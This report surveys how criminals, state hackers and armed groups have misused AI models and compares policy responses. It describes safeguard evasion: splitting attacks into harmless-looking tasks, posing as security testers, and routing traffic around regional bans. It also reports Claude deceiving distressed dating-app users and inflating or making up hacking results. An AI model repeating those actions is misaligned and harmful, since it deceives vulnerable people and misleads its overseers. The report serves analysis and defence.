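A China-based studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Users in the United States paid for additional messages. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not do, and mixed in about one for every three AI personas.

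Anthropic's safeguards did little to prevent this. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, people told a persona about serious illness or distress, and Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

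The studio got around Anthropic's ban on customers in China by sending its traffic through a server in the United States and using resellers that switched between accounts.

### What did a better-resourced group achieve?

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

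The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They built a system that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of the model. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing a way to exploit it. A person needed only two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones.

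Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That would leave 10 to 20 per cent for people, so each operator could in principle do five to ten times as much as before. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which a less experienced criminal might not have known how to do.

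Anthropic did not publish technical traces that would let outsiders check its account or its attribution to China, though it did publish such traces for many of its 2026 cases.

If the operators were in China, Anthropic's regional ban had failed to keep them out. Chip controls do not affect users of a hosted model. Anthropic ended the group's access by banning its accounts as it found them, over about ten days.

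#### Have criminals caught up with states?

By September 2026, Anthropic thought the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored groups was intent, no longer sophistication. Every class of attacker it investigated worked in the same way, and anyone can download software that provides much of the framework for doing so. The activist broke into a larger share of targets than GTG-1002 did, but a political party's website is usually easier to attack than a government agency, and the activist may have had a better model.

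Anthropic's evidence suggests that states still have some advantages. A group that it links to Russian intelligence broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then used guests' details to pick out Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The group had malicious software for Windows, Android and iPhones. When a security product detected one of its programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer recognised it. Criminals could copy this rewriting technique, but most would have less use for a patient search for particular people.

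#### How common is this kind of attack?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a broader sample than the hand-picked cases above. It includes both state-sponsored and non-state users. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which requires adapting to a live target.

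Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. This is some evidence that attackers are using models for more serious work, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic devised the score itself, and it measures how concerning a case is without predicting whether an attack will succeed.

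In January 2025, Google's threat researchers found that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to work faster but had not gained new abilities. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. Both reports came before the 2026 cases, so they do not contradict Anthropic's view that attackers have since become more ambitious.

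Defenders have some reason for hope because the methods are familiar. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns observed so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. An organisation can fix these weaknesses without knowing who the attacker is or where the model runs. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

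### Armed groups and extremists

#### Weapons software

The strongest case of an armed group using an AI model for weapons work comes from northern Yemen, where Anthropic found a cell working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic did not name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthis control much of northern Yemen, so a connection is plausible but unproven.

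The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Anthropic's filters blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across separate sessions. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why.

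Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. The missile with a 2,000-kilometre range was a goal, and writing guidance software is only one part of building such a missile.

A control on foreign access might have made more difference here than in the criminal cases, because the cell relied on a hosted American model for a sustained period. If Anthropic had been able to enforce such a control, the cell would have had to find another model or more engineers, though an open-weight model might have been enough. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the cell had also built simulation software that worked offline without Claude.

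In another case, a small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. The team used rented servers to get round Anthropic's regional ban. It may not be entirely non-state, because it claimed funding from Russian state bodies, though Anthropic could not verify this.

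AI seems to have mattered much less than practice for cartels and other armed groups that already fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that these groups have so far gained "human skill, not AI knowledge" from war zones.

#### Planning attacks

The public cases of AI-assisted attack planning mostly involve individuals. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, while OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information and warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said in court papers that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

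Both attackers used AI, but these cases don't show that they needed it. Both men could have found similar information elsewhere, and a soldier might have known some of it already. Export controls would have made no difference, since both men were Americans using AI in the United States.

Kempkey and her colleagues judge, with moderate confidence, that AI planning help will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They do not estimate how large the effect will be. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because an attacker must still obtain materials and carry out the plan.

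#### Propaganda and stated interest

Extremists have also used AI to make propaganda. After Islamic State gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of the group began circulating video bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders. The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremist media, documented the videos. With AI, supporters could produce something resembling a television broadcast without a studio or a presenter willing to show his face.

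It is harder to show that such material persuades anyone. Most of the content in the influence campaigns that Anthropic studied drew little or no genuine attention. One French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but few real readers seem to have responded. An extremist group with an existing audience might do better. Borders are a weak defence against such material because the tools for making images, voices and text are widely available, and many run on a home computer.

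Other evidence shows only what extremists would like to do with AI. In 2023 a technical support group for Islamic State sympathisers published advice on how to use generative AI without being identified. In 2024 a group aligned with al-Qaeda announced online AI workshops, but the announcement does not prove that anybody learned anything useful. Chan lists further risks from non-state groups, such as attacks that destabilise a country's energy system and drones that find their own targets, but does not present them as events that have happened.

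### Biology

In 2026, Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research. All involved working scientists, most with links to state programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The cases are poor evidence about terrorists, but they show how people get round controls. One platform sent requests through American servers to serve virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. It later sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Chan calls it "safety arbitrage" when users look for the least restrictive system.

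In a second case, a researcher got past the regional ban and used Claude to help plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters still limited the help by confining this work to its weakest models, which mostly assisted with data analysis, study planning and writing.

#### Did AI help novices in a laboratory?

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of tasks that together represented the kind of work needed to produce a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

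The trial mainly measured how many people completed the core series of tasks. In the AI group 5.2 per cent did so, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. Each group had about 76 people, so the difference was four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole series.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation suggests that if AI doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would show no statistically significant difference about seven times in ten.

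A secondary analysis combining results from the separate tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success, making no difference or reducing it. If the gain were real, it might compound over a long series of tasks, reaching about 2.7 times after only three. But this assumes an equal benefit at every step, which the completion figures do not support.

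Nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish, which supports the view that tacit knowledge remained an obstacle in 2025. The result is reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it does not show what they could do with later ones. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its newest models. The trial also did not test experienced biologists or a well-funded group that could keep trying for years.

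### How much can this record support?

The record is good evidence that criminals and armed groups have used AI in certain ways, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so, because a company sees only its own users, and only those who do something it recognises as suspicious. Anthropic, for example, cannot tell whether a gang it bans gives up or moves to another model.

Anthropic's reports mostly don't cover locally run models, though users sometimes reveal them while using Claude. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Investigators may instead discover the use of an open-weight model from the damage it does. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used an open-weight Qwen model to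 generate commands as it ran, and linked it to Russian military hackers. That software ran the model through a hosting service. A program that ran the model on the attacker's own machine would leave even less evidence.

Even when a company catches someone, it may not know whom that person works for. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. The operation targeted foreign governments, but two of the operators were undergraduates, and their hands-on break-ins were all against organisations in China. They could have been working for the state, hoping to impress an employer, or both. Anthropic no longer considers skilled work a reliable sign of a state sponsor.

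Companies also benefit from reporting cases that end with a ban, because these show customers and governments that monitoring works and may strengthen the argument against open-weight models. Anthropic does report some failures. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Independent investigators would still need the original records to judge how complete such admissions are.

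A short record is least informative about rare disasters. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks of some very severe kind occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

Four years without such an attack do not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a true rate of about 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months, because even at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in four years. The actual rate may be far lower. But this calculation assumes a constant rate, and attackers in the fourth year have had much better models than attackers in the first.

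## Should governments deny access, delay it or prepare for it?

People who agree that AI will help some criminals and terrorists still disagree about what governments should do. Some want to keep the most dangerous models away from such groups indefinitely. Others would slow the spread of these models and use the time to strengthen defences. A third group would put nearly all the effort into defences, and a fourth looks to agreements between governments, above all the United States and China.

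Suppose that in January an American company finishes a closed model that can find flaws in the control software of water utilities and write working attacks on them. In July a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model that is about as good at both tasks. That six-month gap is within the range that AISI measured for hacking ability.

### Denial

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for denying access in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They say a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it could let attackers cause a catastrophe. They put AI for biological weapons and for attacks on infrastructure in the second category. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. An attacker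 on infrastructure needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, and utilities often leave flawed software in place for years because they cannot switch the equipment off or because the software's developer has gone out of business.

They also think rival governments can agree on at least this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because Americans would also be in danger if terrorists got them. By the same reasoning, the United States should want China to know where its own advanced chips are.

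The first measure Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is to track chips as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still there. A chip might also need regular authorisation to keep working, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list. These features would go further than the location checks now before Congress, because they could disable a smuggled chip as well as locate it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

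The second measure is to guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. The three do not ask companies to keep out the best intelligence services, because that could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on. They consider publication a greater danger than theft by a rival power, since terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons. They therefore want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities.

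The third measure is to build safeguards into hosted models. Filters would block dangerous requests, while a virologist could get fuller access after proving who she was and why she needed it. Government specialists would test the safeguards, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The paper suggests that companies could remove some safeguards for business customers, but a thief who stole such a customer's API key, as happened in 2026, would get the extra access too.

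In the example, the American company would guard the weights, filter requests about utility software and unlock the model for verified security staff. Preventing the July release would be harder. The US government might be able to forbid an American company to publish, but it would need Beijing's help to stop a Chinese one. If the Chinese company published anyway, only chip controls would remain, and these do little against a gang that needs just a few servers.

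Hendrycks and his colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark scores to support their emphasis on chips. This is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but a dangerous group can download a model that somebody else has trained.

Toner is open to all three measures but rejects the aim of indefinite denial, because any given AI capability becomes cheaper to achieve every year. She doubts that locks on chips would stop terrorists, though she thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about the most advanced AI. When she questions supporters of denial, she finds that many want something milder. They often worry at least as much about humans losing control of AI, and would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two. She accepts that Hendrycks and his co-authors do want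 indefinite denial.

### Delay and adaptation

In Toner's approach, the six months between January and July are an adaptation buffer, a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Keeping new models private lengthens the buffer. Predicting a dangerous ability earlier also lengthens it, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with weapons work.

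Such predictions can be premature. Toner thought companies' tests already gave clear warning that AI would help novices make known pathogens, and that preparation should begin. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, although it was too small to rule one out. Some of the preparations she suggests would also help in a natural pandemic, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against a broad range of viruses, so acting on an early warning would still not have wasted all the money.

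For cyber attacks, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure and helping them change their security practices. Governments could also pay for defensive tools based on the best new models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

In January, the American company would tell the makers of the utility software about the flaws its model had found. It might also give them restricted access to the model. During the spring, officials would help utilities install the fixes and practise running pumps by hand. By July, the open-weight model should find far fewer exploitable flaws.

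Toner admits this could fail. Utilities may be unable to change their practices in time. Someone may also discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

### Resilience

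Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments should invest mainly in resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They reason that denial depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could remove that chokepoint, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on it. Resilience involves many separate defences, so the failure of one matters less.

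They also object that denial would require ever wider powers, perhaps including limits on where AI researchers can move, and ask its supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They want stronger justification for measures that act on predicted harm, burden people who are not responsible for it, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic arguably did all three.

The essay's main evidence comes from computer security. After the first worms spread through the internet, companies began to test software automatically, issue repairs faster and pay outsiders who reported flaws. People did not respond by restricting access to computers. Automated testing tools have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers can download many of these tools free, but defenders have benefited more because they have better access to the systems they are testing.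 The essay concedes that the early years were painful, when fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

In the example, Kapoor and Narayanan would have wanted the work on utilities to begin long before January. With the owners' permission, security teams would use AI to attack hospitals, schools, power grids and water systems. Researchers could earn rewards for reporting flaws in products made outside the technology industry. The July release would make this work more urgent but would not undo it.

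Resilience is difficult to build because many institutions have to act. Congress has to provide money, federal agencies have to work together, and thousands of local bodies have to use the help. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience is "underwhelming". They blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades. They think this is partly why orders to AI companies look attractive, since the president's officials can issue them alone. The essay does not estimate what resilience would cost or say who should pay.

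WannaCry supports both sides of this argument. Microsoft's repair worked regardless of who held the stolen tool, but many organisations had not installed it.

### Agreement between states

A developer in either the United States or China can undo the other country's restrictions, as the Chinese company does in the example. American and Chinese scholars discussed this problem in the Brookings essays, which came out of a long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

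Chan makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on minimum safeguards for their companies' models, so that a criminal refused by one model could not switch to another. They could share information about people caught misusing AI. And they could set up an emergency hotline, which would be useful if a non-state group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

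The replies are sympathetic but doubtful. O'Hanlon expects AI to be hard to inspect and points out that nobody has found a good way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention either. He thinks Chan's measures will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement they can both accept. Qi Haotian prefers small technical steps that can build trust, such as matching safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Zheng Lefeng argues that two countries are too few, because criminals will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng would take the issue to the United Nations.

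Sharing information about misuse may be the hardest of Chan's proposals to carry out. Anthropic believes some of the hackers it has caught were working for the Chinese state. American officials would not want to tell China how Anthropic found them, and China is unlikely to report its own agents. Cooperation looks easier for crimes that neither government sponsors, such as extorting hospitals, but investigators often can't tell at first whether a state is involved.

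#### A treaty on chips

Some proposals would go further and adapt the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. A treaty on AI chips could require states to declare their large clusters and admit inspectors, much like the scheme Barnett discusses.

Zheng attributes the nuclear system's success to strict control of materials, governments' duty to regulate people and companies on their territory, and a shared view that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that this system can be transferred directly to AI, because models and computing power are spread across civilian businesses. The duty to regulate and the shared view look easier to copy than the control of materials. Resolution 1540, for instance, already requires governments to pass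 laws against private weapons programmes, and a similar resolution could cover specified uses of AI without requiring governments to track chips.

The purpose of a treaty also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to stop superintelligence from being built too soon, which is a different goal from keeping existing abilities from criminals. Inspections of large data centres suit the first goal better, because a gang with three servers would probably be too small for inspectors to notice. Hendrycks and his co-authors are sceptical of a treaty to halt dangerous AI. They expect military leaders to want the abilities it would forbid, and each side to suspect the other of cheating unless there is a way to check.

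Negotiations would almost certainly take longer than six months, as they did among the nuclear suppliers. A treaty therefore could not affect the July release in the example, though it might affect models several years later. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

#### The official talks

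The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on a hotline. Their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive, according to Zheng. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides left chip controls out of those talks. On 25 September, the White House announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Bessent had named cyber attacks by non-state actors as one of the risks under discussion, according to the news site Arab 48 (2026). But in its announcement, the White House did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or who would run it.

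Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The Chinese account did promise more cooperation on AI in general, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump told reporters that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports.

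The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In a commentary republished by Wallstreetcn, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said the governments would have to decide more basic matters: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly.

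Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. In the example, a working channel could help in August if an attack on an American city's water supply seemed to come from China, because Chinese officials could use it to deny involvement and help identify the gang responsible. The channel would not prevent the July release unless the governments also agreed to discuss dangerous models before companies published them.

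Rivalry limits how far the talks can go. The US government tightened its controls on chips days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks.

### Can defenders repair things in time?

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose that utilities repair a share p of their remaining vulnerable systems each month. After L months, the share still vulnerable is

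(1 − p)^L

AISI's estimates put L between four and seven months. The repair rates below are only illustrations.

| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

Three extra months help most when defenders work at a moderate speed. If they repair only 5 per cent of systems a month, most systems remain exposed with or without the delay, and it would be better to speed up repairs. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 per cent leaves 41 per cent of systems vulnerable after four months, while adding a three-month delay at the 5 per cent rate leaves 70 per cent vulnerable. This favours Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities wherever defenders are slow, provided that money and training can make them faster.

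But Hendrycks and his colleagues could point to the bottom row. If there were 10,000 systems, about 80 would still be vulnerable after seven months of very fast repairs, and a terrorist might need only one. The formula is also too optimistic about the last few systems, because utilities will probably fix the easy ones first and be left with equipment that nobody can repair, which they would have to replace or disconnect from the internet.

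Better data could narrow this disagreement. Governments could measure how long hospitals and utilities take to install a security patch after a warning, and whether AI tools shorten that time. Finding a flaw faster does not help much if a small utility has nobody to install the patch. Researchers could also check whether attacks increase after a capable open-weight model appears, and whether the victims had ignored earlier warnings.

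The answer may depend on the threat. A software company can patch millions of machines at once, but no government can do the same for human immune systems. Someone could therefore support a ban on publishing models with expert skill in virology while accepting open-weight models that are good at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those stages without restricting the model.

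### Who bears the cost?

Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures, because each approach burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and people differ over which burdens are acceptable.

| Approach | Ordinary users | Researchers | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Identity checks, more refused requests, fewer open models | Must justify access and may be unable to study the weights | Depend on foreign companies for the strongest models |
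| Delay | Wait months for some new models | Wait too, unless a company selects them | May hear about flaws and get repairs late |
| Resilience | Higher taxes or utility bills | Few limits on AI, more checks on biological orders | May be unable to afford the defences |
| US-Chinese agreement | Two governments may share records of suspected misuse | Fewer alternatives if one model refuses a legitimate request | Live with rules made by others |

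Hendrycks and his co-authors compare identity checks for AI with the rules for dangerous biological materials, which scientists already accept. The comparison seems fair for a few specialised abilities. It is weaker for hacking skills, because the same model helps ordinary programmers fix their own software, and a company would have to check a large number of people to cover everyone who asked about a security flaw.

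Qi worries that restrictions will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. An open-weight model may be the only advanced system that a hospital or university in a poor country can afford to adapt and keep. If the July release never happens, the people who defend the country's water supply will lose a tool along with its criminals, and they may have no place in an American company's restricted programme. Qi therefore wants limits on specific dangerous uses and technical help for countries that lack trained regulators.

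Relying on resilience doesn't remove this inequality. If the United States repairs its utilities by July and a poorer country can't, criminals with the new model may target the poorer country. Its government could reasonably prefer a longer delay, even if the wait frustrates American researchers, as long as it gets help with repairs in the meantime.

People also fear different mistakes. Hendrycks and his colleagues stress that nobody can recall a published model, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency restrictions will permanently expand state power. Putting an expiry date on restrictions would address some of their concern, because officials would have to justify renewing them. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the ability must never reach the public, because nobody could recall an open-weight model published after the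 restrictions expired.
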